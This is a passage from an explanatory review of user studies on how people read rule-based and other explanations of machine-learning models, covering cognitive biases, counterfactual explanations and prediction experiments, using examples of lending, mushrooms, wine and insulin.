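People make a similar mistake with probabilities when they confuse the probability of Y given A with the probability of A given Y. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) calls this confusion of the inverse. It cites an experiment in which about half of the participants mostly gave the inverse when they estimated how likely something was to belong to a class. For a rule, this means confusing precision with recall. The rule "there is a guarantor, so the model approves" has a precision of 100%, because the model approves every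 applicant with a guarantor, but a recall of only 45%, because 250 of the 550 approved applicants have one.

The review's summary table recommends training in probability theory to reduce this confusion, but the review also cites a study in which such training did not work. That leaves its other suggestion, wording the "if-then" link unambiguously.

### Twenty ways to misread a rule

Confusion of the inverse is one of twenty biases in the review. Kliegr and colleagues took them from general psychology and worked out how each might affect someone reading rules that a program learned from data. They found no studies of these biases in machine learning, so most of the list consists of well-founded guesses. The table groups all twenty by the kind of mistake.

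| Kind of mistake | Biases in the review | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the logic | Confusion of the inverse; misunderstanding of "and" | Clearer wording, diagrams |
| Misjudging the conditions | Believing a description because it fits a stereotype (representativeness); averaging probabilities instead of multiplying them; preferring a narrow category to a wider one that contains it (disjunction fallacy); treating all conditions as equally important (unit bias); wanting irrelevant information (information bias); marking a conclusion down because of a weak extra reason (weak evidence effect) | Counts instead of percentages, information on how strongly each condition predicts the outcome, removal of weak conditions |
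| Trusting too few cases | Base-rate neglect; insensitivity to sample size; overconfidence | Absolute numbers, margins of error |
| Favouring the familiar, striking or expected | Availability (how easily examples come to mind); recognition; dislike of unknown conditions (ambiguity aversion); negativity bias; confirmation bias | Descriptions of each condition, neutral words, evidence for and against, more time |
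| Reacting to the other rules on the screen | Repetition making a claim more believable (reiteration effect); repetition making it more likeable (mere exposure); primacy effect; contrast with worse options | Removal of redundant rules, strongest rules first, a search box instead of a long list |

Some people may read the "and" in a rule as "or". In one of the cited experiments, people shaded a diagram to show what they understood by "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". About a quarter shaded everyone in either group instead of only those in both. Anyone who reads Anna's rule this way will think it also covers Carla, who has never defaulted, and will wonder why the model refused her. The review recommends joining whole statements, as in "the applicant earns at least £30,000 and the applicant has never defaulted". This avoids the ambiguity of a sentence like "He invited friends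 and colleagues", which can mean people in either group or only those in both.

The phrase about the bank teller comes from a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asked whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% of people chose it. The extra detail made the description more convincing but less likely to be true, and extra conditions might do the same to a rule. In one study, paying people for correct answers reduced the error rate from 58% to 33%. Other studies reduced or eliminated the error by using counts instead of probabilities.

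Giving counts is also the review's main remedy for readers who notice a rule's precision but ignore how many cases it rests on. In the first example with 100 applicants, the lender could replace "precision 87%, coverage 60%" with "60 people met this condition, and the model approved 52 of them". There is strong evidence for this bias. When Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60% of newborns were boys, only 22% of participants correctly chose the small one.

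The list is less useful for predicting how people will react to a particular rule, because some of the biases should have opposite effects. For example, information bias should make people like a rule better when it has an extra, irrelevant condition, but the weak evidence effect should make them find the rule less convincing. Finding out which effect is stronger requires testing rules on people.

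### Which rules people find convincing

In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) ran five experiments in which 390 crowdworkers in the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments. In the first three, participants saw two rules with the same conclusion and chose the more plausible one. In one pair, about edible mushrooms, the short rule had one condition, a smell of anise, and the long rule had four, about the gills, stalk, ring and spore colour.

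The two rules in a pair were mostly about equally precise and covered about the same number of cases, so there was no statistical reason to prefer the longer one. People still preferred it in two of the four datasets, and they did not prefer the shorter one in any. The rank correlation between length and plausibility (1 is a perfect match, 0 is none) was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for quality of life in cities, but close to zero for films and traffic accidents.

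This makes redundant conditions more of a problem. Adding car ownership to Anna's rule may even make it more convincing, and readers may then think the car matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues also cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short.

A second experiment tested whether people preferred long rules because they misunderstood "and". New participants first had to pass a quiz in which one of the rules had conditions that could not both be true. Among those who passed, the preference for long rules disappeared for cities and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. However, the share of people removed for failing also rose, from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful readers, so the change can't be attributed to a better understanding of "and" alone.

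In the third experiment, people saw how often each rule was right and how many cases it covered. One rule about bad films covered 995 films and was right about 52% of them, while the alternative covered 55 films and was right about 53%. Participants tended to favour the rule with the higher precision, with a correlation of 0.24, and the number of cases had no measurable effect. This casts some doubt on the remedy in the review, because the descriptions already gave the counts in plain words alongside the percentages.

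Rules were also generally more convincing if they contained at least one condition that other participants rated as highly relevant. The exception was rules about traffic accidents, where most of the conditions were geographic groupings of countries. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspect this was because such groupings correlate with accidents without causing them. How well known a condition was, measured by the prominence of its Wikipedia page, made no significant difference.

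These experiments test which rules people find plausible, but people may not understand a rule they find plausible. They could believe a rule with one familiar condition and three redundant ones even if it describes the model poorly.

### Taking advice from an office plant

Even a reader who reasons with perfect logic can mistake a cause of the AI's output for a cause in the world. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether explanations encourage this mistake. Participants imagined that their friend Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked them for advice.

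The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. The first group read nothing about AI. The second read that an AI system uses certain features to predict whether people earn at least £30,000, and that it predicts a lower salary for Tom. The third group also got a counterfactual explanation for each feature. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

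Of the nine features, an advanced degree and the sector Tom works in could plausibly affect his salary. Renting a penthouse, wearing expensive clothes and getting expensive haircuts are more likely to result from it. An office plant and a smart watch seem unrelated to it. The other two features were sleep and skiing trips.

For each feature, participants rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would expect people with this feature to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature, such as by getting a plant, to try to increase his salary. The last question measures whether participants believe the feature causes higher salaries, because getting a plant wouldn't help Tom if plants were only correlated with them.

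People who saw the counterfactual explanations were significantly more willing to recommend action than either of the other groups. The prediction alone did not affect this answer. It did raise people's expectation that the features go along with higher salaries, but adding the explanations did not raise it significantly further. So the explanations seem to have changed what people thought would help Tom, not just how well they thought the features predict salaries. The effect was small overall and absent for the degree and the sector, which most people already considered good advice.

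The second experiment, with 271 participants, repeated the first but gave half of each group a note about correlation and causation. For people who saw explanations, the note said that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations concern these correlations, not what actually causes higher salaries. The note appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

Without the note, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend action than the prediction alone did. But this time the prediction alone also had an effect compared with hearing nothing about AI, so some of the causal over-reading may begin before any explanation is given. With the note, the explanation group's willingness fell to about the level of the prediction groups but stayed above that of people who had heard nothing about AI. A single line of small print would probably do less than a note that people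 see repeatedly.

People who saw the explanations learned that each feature would raise the predicted salary, whereas the prediction group knew only that the system used it. A sentence such as "office plants count in favour of a high salary" might have had the same effect as a counterfactual explanation. The experiments therefore show that adding these explanations changed people's advice, but not that the counterfactual form was responsible.

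Tešić and Hahn did not test rules, and each of their explanations concerned a single feature. Applying their result to rules is still a reasonable inference, because a rule such as "Tom has no office plant and doesn't ski, so the system predicts a low salary" also invites the reader to look for something to change. In the insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues, participants asked for a causal rationale. But a rule doesn't describe a change and its result, which is what makes a counterfactual explanation sound like advice. Tešić and Hahn also suspect that explanations combining several features would have less influence, and most rules combine several. The effect of a rule could therefore be weaker, and only an experiment with rules can show by how much.

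A note about correlation also needs careful wording. The office plant would change the system's prediction, so it is a cause of the output. If Tom applied for a loan and the lender used this system to estimate his salary, a note that the plant is "only a correlation" could mislead him into thinking it has no effect on the decision.

### Easy to understand, easy to over-read

Feature weights and charts also lead people to conclusions that don't follow. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues measured how often this happens with four types of explanation. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, looked at models that predict the risk of a chronic disease from seven features, such as glucose level and body mass index. About half saw explanations of a decision tree, and the rest saw explanations of a logistic regression,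 which adds up weighted features.

The first type of explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall. The second was a map of how the prediction for one person changes with two of the features. The third was a counterfactual explanation, and the fourth was the model itself, printed as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. Participants could check one against the explanation, but the other was about something related that the explanation did not contain, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". After a counterfactual explanation that mentioned glucose and body mass index, the second kind of statement might be that these two features were the most important. The explanation doesn't establish this, because the smallest change that alters a prediction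 need not involve the most important features.

On the first kind of statement, 85% were right with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual explanation and 50% with the printed model. On the second kind, people did best with the counterfactual explanation, but only 39% were right. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Participants chose "cannot infer" 1.9 times on average, although it was the right answer four times out of eight.

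Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easier an explanation is to understand, the more people read into it. Their results only partly support this. As predicted, the map and the bar chart were easier to understand than the counterfactual explanation and led to more over-reading. But the printed model was about as hard as the counterfactual explanation, and its readers did not recognise its limits significantly more often than readers of the two easy formats. Each format also needed its own statements for participants to judge, and some may have been harder to judge than others.

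When a statement could be checked, people who got it right were more confident than people who got it wrong. When it could not be checked, people who wrongly thought they could tell whether it was true were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and the printed model. A user's confidence is therefore a bad guide to whether they have inferred more than the explanation supports. People who read the explanations well, as measured by the checkable statements, did no better on the uncheckable ones.

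The study used a decision tree rather than separate if-then rules, but a printed tree is a set of rules in another form. Participants tended to assume that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important, which isn't always true. The lender's smallest tree, for example, tests for a guarantor first, but income and past defaults decide most of its approvals. Participants read too much into explanations of the decision tree more often than into explanations of the logistic regression. Trees have a reputation for being easy to read, so this result is a reason for caution about rules.

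### Do warnings and extra explanations help?

If people read too much into an explanation because it lacks something they want to know, giving them that information might solve the problem. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, first explored this idea in interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The interviewees looked at a model that scores applications for a higher credit card limit, and at three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves. An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve shows how the model's output for one person changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

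The interviewees understood what each explanation contained. When the explanation alone didn't answer a question, they usually made up an assumption that let them answer it. Seven of the nine thought the features in the counterfactual explanation were the most important. All nine judged importance by the size or shape of an ICE curve. Four assumed that a feature with a negative weight would help if Alex increased it, although a weight for the current value doesn't show what another value would do.

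Next, the interviewees saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained every answer. Many stuck with their favourite and used the others selectively. One had wrongly inferred feature importance from the ICE curves, saw that the feature attribution seemed to agree, and took this as proof that the method was sound. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. Another interviewee read the feature attribution but still believed that the features in a counterfactual explanation are the important ones, because nothing had challenged that belief.

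The researchers then built a chatbot that first checks whether the displayed explanation can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot says why and shows a complementary explanation that can. They tested this online with 316 people, using only feature attributions and ICE curves. One group saw an explanation with a brief description. A second used a reduced chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits but didn't show a complementary one, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the correct answer was that the explanation didn't show what the question asked about.

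| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that states the limits | Chatbot that also adds an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These gains are large, and they don't seem to come just from people learning to answer "cannot tell" more often. That would have lowered accuracy on the answerable questions, but for feature attributions that accuracy rose. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since people in the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with ten for the others. It is unlikely to explain the gap between the two chatbots, whose users spent almost the same time. People took the test right after the practice, so the results don't show how long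 the improvement lasts.

The online study showed that stating an explanation's limits helps, and that adding a suitable explanation helps further. Participants who used the full chatbot also found it more useful than those who only learned what the explanation could not show. But the study had no group that received extra explanations without a statement of limits, so the evidence that extra explanations alone are not enough comes from the nine interviews, which had no comparison group.

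The warning may have worked partly because of its timing. The chatbot mentioned a limit when someone asked a question to which it applied. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper without a user test, argues that listing every limit in advance is impractical and would overwhelm people. It suggests pairing explanations so that each provides the information that readers of the other are most likely to guess wrongly. A good second explanation adds something new but shares enough with the first for people to connect the two.

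Their paper does cover rules. It says that when rules and trees are fitted to a complex model, readers don't learn how faithfully the rules imitate the model or how the features are related. It also says that rules and counterfactual explanations pair poorly, because both concern the feature values that determine the outcome and so largely repeat each other. That is fair for a complete set of rules. But a single rule, such as the one about Ben's guarantor, doesn't show what would happen if its conditions weren't met, and a counterfactual explanation would add that information.

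Participants in the Navigator study did not see rules, so its remedy can only be applied to rules by analogy. To counter the "only if" reading, the lender could print Anna's rule and add, "The model also approves some people who do not meet these conditions." The complementary explanation would be the rule about guarantors, which describes some of those people. If the model is too complex to list the other routes to approval, the lender can run it on applicants outside the rule and report how many it approves. In the example with 1,000 applicants, that would be at least the 100 low earners with a guarantor.

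## Do rules help users predict what the AI will decide?

People who read too much into a rule may still apply it correctly to the cases it covers. Researchers test this by asking people to predict the model's decision on a new case. They call the task forward simulation because people work from the features to the output, as the model does. For the invented lender, researchers could show somebody Anna's rule and ask what the model will decide about a new applicant who earns £35,000 and has never defaulted.

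In counterfactual simulation, participants see a case and its decision and have to find a change to the input that would alter the decision. For Carla, either a higher income or a guarantor would be a right answer. Some studies use a simpler version, where the researchers make the change and participants only predict the result.

The right answer in both tasks is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. People can often work out that answer without any explanation, from common sense or from examples they have already seen. A high score therefore means little unless another group, or the same people at another time, did the task without the explanation.

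### Sure answers and forced answers

The strongest early result in favour of rules came from a 2018 test of Anchors by its developers on 26 students with some training in machine learning. The students looked through ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new cases, before and after seeing an explanation. Each student got anchors for one dataset and weights from LIME for the other. They also predicted how a system would answer questions about two photographs. They were told to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident.

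| | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: cases answered | 80% | 89% | 43% |
| Income: answers that were right | 55% | 68% | 100% |
| Reoffending: cases answered | 64% | 55% | 25% |
| Reoffending: answers that were right | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| First photograph: cases answered | 40% | 72% | 32% |
| First photograph: answers that were right | 62% | 58% | 93% |

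With an anchor, the students were almost always right when they answered. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income data compared with 28 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. LIME's weights made them more willing to answer on the income data and the photographs, but not on the reoffending data. The weights did not always make them more accurate, and on the first photograph they were slightly less accurate with LIME than with no explanation.

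However, the students with anchors left most cases unanswered. *Nothing Else Matters*, the forerunner of Anchors, distinguishes how often people think they can predict the model from how accurate they are when they do, and the two have to be considered together. On the income data, the students with anchors predicted about 43% of all cases correctly and got none wrong. Those with LIME predicted about 61% correctly and got 28% wrong. Which result is better depends on how serious a wrong prediction would be.

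Some cases go unanswered because a rule doesn't cover every applicant. Ben's rule, "there is a guarantor, so the model approves", covers 250 of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, and a reader can be certain that the model approves all 250. The model approves 300 of the other 750 and refuses 450, but the rule gives no information about which are which. A reader who answers "I don't know" for all 750 answers only the 250 covered cases, all correctly. A reader who tosses a coin for the 750 will be correct for about 62% of all applicants. A reader who misreads the rule as "only if" and predicts 750 refusals will be correct for 70%, which is better than guessing only because the model refuses more of that group than it approves.

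The same rule can look excellent or mediocre depending on how a study treats cases the rule doesn't cover. If the students had answered every question, guessing at random when unsure, the anchor group would have scored about 72% on the income data, ahead of LIME's 66%, but about 62% on the reoffending data, behind LIME's 77%.

In a 2020 study, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, on film reviews and tabular data. They required participants to answer every question, to avoid favouring explanations that apply to very few cases. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, so that participants could not take an answer directly from an explanation. Most of the methods gave no clear benefit. LIME helped people predict the model on tabular data, while Anchors did not clearly help on either kind of data. In the counterfactual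 task, neither had a clear advantage over the other.

These results contradict the Anchors study less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. The Anchors study mainly measured whether people know when a rule applies and can then apply it. Hase and Bansal measured how much of the model's behaviour people can predict after seeing a few explanations, which is a hard test for a rule that covers few cases. The Anchors figures are also rough, since each comes from only about half of the 26 students. After a second explanation, accuracy with anchors on the income data fell from 100% to 87%, and accuracy with LIME on the reoffending data fell from 98% to 73%.

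### Sets of rules and lists of rules

Another early study often counted as evidence for rules compared them only with other rules. In 2016, the developers of a method for learning decision sets showed each of 47 students on a data mining course a model that diagnoses six diseases, either as an unordered decision set or as an ordered rule list.

Ten of the questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether they were enough to be certain of a particular disease. The students got 97% right with the set and 82% with the list. Two further questions asked the students to describe in plain words which patients the model would diagnose with a given disease. 81% of the descriptions were right with the set and 17% with the list, although the students with the list took over three times as long and wrote almost four times as many words.

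The students' typical mistake with the list was to forget that a rule applies only when all the earlier rules have failed. If the conditions of those earlier rules are counted, a rule in the list had about eight conditions on average, compared with about three in the set. Students with either format also sometimes described only one rule when several led to the same disease. They made this mistake even though they could see all the rules, so it is not surprising that people who see only one rule forget there may be others.

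The experiment shows that the arrangement of rules matters a great deal, but it can't show whether rules work better than weights. *Rules or Weights?* reports mixed findings on that question. Besides Anchors and the study by Hase and Bansal, it cites a large comparison in which decision trees were easier to follow than weighted sums, and a text-editing study in which weights helped more.

### Seven ways to use an explanation

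To find out why the results conflict, *Rules or Weights?* first looked at how people use the two formats. Twenty-four undergraduates thought aloud while predicting the output of a small neural network, which sorted either wines or mushrooms into two types. Each case had at most six attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content or a mushroom's height. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2", so participants could not rely on knowing which mushrooms look poisonous.

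The rules came from a decision tree and the weights from a linear model, both fitted to the network as global surrogates. To use the weights exactly, a person multiplies each attribute's value by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means Type 2, and a negative total means Type 1. The students used seven strategies.

| Task | Format | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Weights | Do the multiplication roughly, for the attributes with the largest effects |
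| Forward | Weights | Skip the arithmetic and judge by whether the influential attributes look high or low |
| Forward | Rules | Follow the tree from the top, comparing one attribute at a time with its threshold |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Work out how far the total is from zero and divide by one attribute's weight |
| Counterfactual | Weights | Move an influential attribute until the decision seems likely to change |
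| Counterfactual | Rules | Move an attribute across a threshold, usually the one at the top or bottom of the path |
| Counterfactual | Either | Repeat a change from an earlier case |

Following a decision tree requires no arithmetic and leads to a definite answer. With weights, several students gave up on calculating the exact sum, and one found it hard to decide whenever the total was close to zero.

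### Rules against weights on wine and mushrooms

The main experiment had 340 participants, recruited online, and more than 27,000 trials. Each participant saw only rules, only weights, or a hybrid that randomly showed one or the other for each explained case. Some participants got simple explanations (trees with two levels or linear models with three attributes), and others got more complex ones (three levels or six attributes).

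Participants first predicted the network's output for 40 cases and learned the right answer after each one. They then tried to change its output in 40 more cases by altering one attribute, without learning whether they had succeeded. The explanation was visible in half of the trials and hidden in the rest, so the experiment tested both reading and memory. Both surrogates agreed with the network on 90% of the cases shown, so a participant who followed either explanation perfectly would have scored 90% on the prediction task, compared with about 50% for guessing.

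People who got rules were much more accurate when they could see the tree. On the mushrooms they scored 78.7% with the tree and 63.9% without it, and on the wines 74.8% and 63.9%. For people who got weights and for the hybrid group, accuracy was about the same with or without the tree.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, prediction with the explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
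| Wine, prediction with the explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine, changing the network's output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

In the prediction task on the wine data, weights had an advantage when users had to remember the explanation. The study reports no significant advantage for weights when the explanation was on the screen.

A tree is hard to remember because a person has to recall the exact thresholds and which attribute comes next on each branch. The same attribute can also occur twice with different thresholds. One student remembered the alcohol threshold of 11 at the top of the wine tree and a lower alcohol threshold further down, but another compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. A mistake near the top of a tree can make every later step irrelevant. With weights, a rough memory is often good enough. A person who remembers only that alcohol counts towards Type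 2 and a vinegar taste counts against it can still judge many wines, and can adjust this impression after each mistake.

The equal scores with and without weights could mean that people had memorized the weights, but they could also mean that the weights never helped much. No group did the whole experiment without explanations, so nobody knows what people would have learned from the right answers alone. The weights probably helped with the wines, because people who had seen weights scored higher than people who had seen rules when neither group could see an explanation. There is less reason to think they helped with the mushrooms, where people who could see the weights scored 65.6%, hardly more than the 63.9% scored by people trying to remember a tree.

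### Why the data changes the winner

*Rules or Weights?* gives two likely reasons why rules did better on the mushrooms. The mushroom tree was slightly smaller, with two fewer endpoints, and the mushroom data was less linear. A linear model has one weight per attribute, so a higher value always shifts the prediction in the same direction. Suppose mushrooms of medium width are mostly Type 1, while narrow and wide ones are mostly Type 2. A tree can capture this pattern by testing width twice, but a single weight for width cannot.

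Both surrogates agreed with the network equally often on the test cases, so the weights cannot have done worse because they gave wrong answers more often. A more likely reason is that they were harder to use approximately. The evidence for this comes from CoXAM, a computer model of a participant that the study fitted to each person's answers. CoXAM chooses among the strategies by weighing expected accuracy against time. Simulated participants who judged wines by impression were right 73% of the time, compared with 48% for those who tried rough arithmetic. For mushrooms, the figures were 53% and 63%. The study attributes this difference between wines and mushrooms partly to the size of the numbers, which made the sums harder for wines. These percentages are simulated, but CoXAM's accuracy on the prediction task closely tracked that of real people across the experiment's conditions.

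CoXAM also suggests that speed is a reason to prefer rules when accuracy is about equal. On the wines, CoXAM took about nine seconds to follow the tree and eleven to judge by weights. In the hybrid condition, it mostly used the tree, even though judging by weights was slightly more accurate.

The results apply to people who understood the displays. Another 300 people did not take part because they failed the screening questions about how to read the displays, so nearly half of those who tried could not reliably read an explanation with at most six attributes, even after a tutorial.

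### Why changing a decision is harder than predicting one

Success rates were far lower in the counterfactual task than in the prediction task, but the rates are not directly comparable. Guessing between two types is right 50% of the time, whereas a random change to a random attribute may succeed much less often. The counterfactual task is also harder than prediction, which only requires following one path to its end. To change the decision, users must work out why the case ended up there, choose an attribute, a direction and an amount, and then check where the altered case would go.

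People who used the tree often skipped the last step. For example, the lender's smallest tree tests for a guarantor, income and past defaults, in that order. An applicant with no guarantor, a low income and a past default is refused at the income test, so the obvious change is to raise their income. But this only takes them to the test for past defaults, where the model refuses them again. The same change would have worked for Carla, who has no past defaults. Many participants probably also reused changes that had seemed to work earlier. CoXAM's simulations suggest that people with rules did this in about 43% of counterfactual trials, and it was the least successful strategy.

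Even a person who read the tree perfectly could mispredict the network's decision, because the tree only approximated the network. In the wine simulations with the tree in view, moving an attribute across a threshold changed the tree's prediction 61% of the time but the network's only 33%. The tree agreed with the network on 90% of ordinary cases, but this did not guarantee that it would agree on altered ones. LORE's counterfactual rules have the same weakness.

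A sharp threshold can make this worse. Participants were told to make the smallest sufficient change, and those given rules made smaller changes than those given weights, probably because they remembered the thresholds and stopped just past them. If the tree's alcohol threshold is 11% but the network's decision changes nearer 11.5%, raising a wine to 11.1% passes the tree's threshold without changing the network's decision. The simulated participants did better when they went further past the threshold. For the mushrooms, where the tree suited the data better, rules and weights did not differ significantly.

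### "Because" and "if only"

A counterfactual explanation shows how a change would affect the decision, so it might teach people more about a model than a statement of what caused the decision. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that judges whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach.

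Participants judged whether each of 40 people was over the limit and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also got counterfactual explanations, such as "John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5." Another got causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units." A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations.

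Average accuracy over both halves was 63.6% with counterfactual explanations, 61.4% with causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant. All three scores are low, since random guessing would score 50%. People's opinions differed more than their accuracy did. They found the counterfactual explanations clearly more satisfying and trustworthy than the causal ones, which tended to get lower ratings than no explanation.

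This is weak evidence against rules, because the causal explanations were not rules. "John is over the limit because he drank 5 units" contains no threshold, and it isn't true of everybody who drinks five units, since a heavier person who drank more slowly may be under the limit. Warren and colleagues point out that general rules, which describe how the features determine the outcome, have done better in other studies. The result does suggest that naming only the decisive feature does little to help people predict the next case.

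Accuracy depended more on the type of feature than on the type of explanation. In both halves, people did best on gender, and by the second half they had improved on stomach fullness but not on units, weight or duration. This happened in all three groups, so the improvement came from practice and not from the explanations. Accuracy also tended to be lower for features that took more different values in the experiment. A rule could help with these, since a condition like "more than 4 units" turns a number into a yes-or-no question. But whether someone is over the legal limit depends on all five features together, so a rule with a fixed threshold for units would need other conditions or have many exceptions.

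### Finding the conditions is not predicting

Delaunay reports the most favourable result for rules, but from a different task. The 280 participants estimated a person's risk of obesity or of reoffending, saw an AI model's estimate, and then ticked the features they thought the model had used. Each group got a rule, a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation or no explanation. Half of the explanations were bullet points and half were bar charts. In the chart for a rule, each bar showed how much a condition added to the confidence in the prediction. In one example, a family history of obesity gave 50% confidence, an age between 23 and 26 raised it to 71%, and a lack of exercise raised it to 90%.

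In the obesity task, when people were shown rules, typically nine in ten of the features they ticked were in the rule. The share was a little over half for people shown feature attributions and about three in ten for those shown counterfactual explanations, who did no better than people shown no explanation. People shown rules also felt that they understood the model better. Delaunay concludes that rules are the most effective way to explain how a model works.

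The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it counted an answer as right if it matched the explanation. A participant who copied a redundant condition from a rule got full marks for it. Participants shown a counterfactual explanation could lose marks for ticking features the model did use, because the explanation names only a few changes that would alter the decision, and the model may well use other features too. Delaunay acknowledges that predicting new cases or answering what-if questions would test a deeper understanding, and expects counterfactual explanations to do better on those tests.

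For obesity, people found more of the relevant features when rules and feature attributions were given in words rather than charts, but charts worked better for counterfactual explanations. Charts also left people more confident in their own estimates. However, how well people thought they understood the model did not correlate with how well they picked out the features, and some people in the group without explanations didn't seem to notice that they had received none.

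### When a rule helps with the next case

Across the experiments, rules had the clearest advantage when people could look at them while deciding. A bank employee with the rule on the screen is like the people who scored 79% on the mushrooms, while a customer who read it once in a letter is closer to those who scored 64%. For people who must rely on memory, weights may be better, at least if each feature counts in one direction.

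Thresholds help for a similar reason. Checking whether an income is at least £30,000 takes no judgement, whereas adding up weights does. Thresholds work best if the model changes its decision at or near them. A threshold taken from a surrogate model may be good enough for predicting typical cases but not for finding the smallest change that would alter a decision.

The evidence that shorter rules help users is mixed. In *Rules or Weights?*, people did not answer significantly worse with three-level trees than with two-level trees. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment in which more complex rules took longer to use and felt harder, but had little effect on accuracy. The people in both experiments were willing to make the effort, and neither experiment tested rules with 20 conditions, which exact methods sometimes produce. The rule lists in the diagnosis study show that accuracy suffers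 when people have to keep track of many conditions that are not written next to the rule.

The firmest limit on predicting from a rule is that it covers only some cases. A decision tree has a path for every possible case, so the people who used one in *Rules or Weights?* never met a case that their explanation did not cover. Someone who has only Anna's rule will constantly meet cases it does not cover, so the good scores with trees are no evidence of how well that person will predict. More rules can fill some of the gaps, but the user then has to find the right one. Even a rule that applies may not help much. Van der Waa and colleagues found that rules did not make people any better at predicting a system's advice on insulin doses.

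## Do rules help users find the decisive factor and judge the advice?

Users of an AI system usually have to decide whether to follow its advice rather than predict it. A loan officer, for example, usually has the advice on the screen already. A rule could help by showing which factor decided the case. In their insulin study, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people learn to find this factor in one experiment and whether they make better decisions in another.

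### Finding the decisive factor

Each experiment had 45 participants in three equal groups. They were healthy Dutch adults who imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose between a higher and a lower insulin dose than usual. One group got contrastive rules, which gave the system's thresholds for its advice and for the alternative. Another got contrastive examples, a pair of similar past situations in which different advice had proved correct. The third got no explanation.

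Each situation listed three of nine possible factors. Six of the nine affected the dose. For instance, more than one unit of alcohol called for a lower dose, and less than six hours of sleep called for a higher one. The other three, such as the person's mood, did not affect it.

In the first experiment, participants saw 18 situations with the system's advice, and two of the groups also saw an explanation. All participants then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and picked the factor that would decide it, without seeing the advice or an explanation. Unlike participants in Delaunay's experiment, they couldn't copy the answer from an explanation.

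People who had seen rules picked the decisive factor significantly more often than people who had seen examples or no explanation. Examples were no better than no explanation. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved people's predictions of the advice.

The rule group also rated their understanding of the system higher than the group without explanations did. However, these ratings were a poor measure of actual understanding. Across all participants, they had a correlation of −0.01 with correct predictions and 0.19 with correctly identified factors, and neither was significant.

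### Following the advice

The second experiment used 45 new participants and a system that was right only two thirds of the time. The system had the wrong threshold for three of the six factors. For example, the correct dose was higher above 26 degrees, but the system raised the dose only above 31. During 18 practice situations, participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct. In the 30 test situations, they saw the advice and the explanation and chose a dose.

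People who got either kind of explanation followed the advice more often than people who got none. The evidence was strong for example-based explanations (p < .001) but very weak for rules (p = .049). A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below .05. The result for rules also comes from an analysis that left out one person in the rule group, who had followed the advice only a third of the time. With about 15 people per group, one unusual person can determine whether a result is significant, and Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion affected the outcome.

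Neither format significantly improved people's decisions. How well participants thought they could tell right advice from wrong did not correlate significantly with how many correct decisions they made.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations led people to follow the advice more often "even when incorrect". They counted right and wrong advice together, so this doesn't follow directly, but some arithmetic supports it. Suppose the advice is right in a share $q$ of cases, and an explanation makes people follow all advice more often by the same amount $\Delta$, whether it is right or wrong. With two options to choose from, the share of correct decisions changes by

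$$q\Delta - (1-q)\Delta = (2q-1)\Delta.$$

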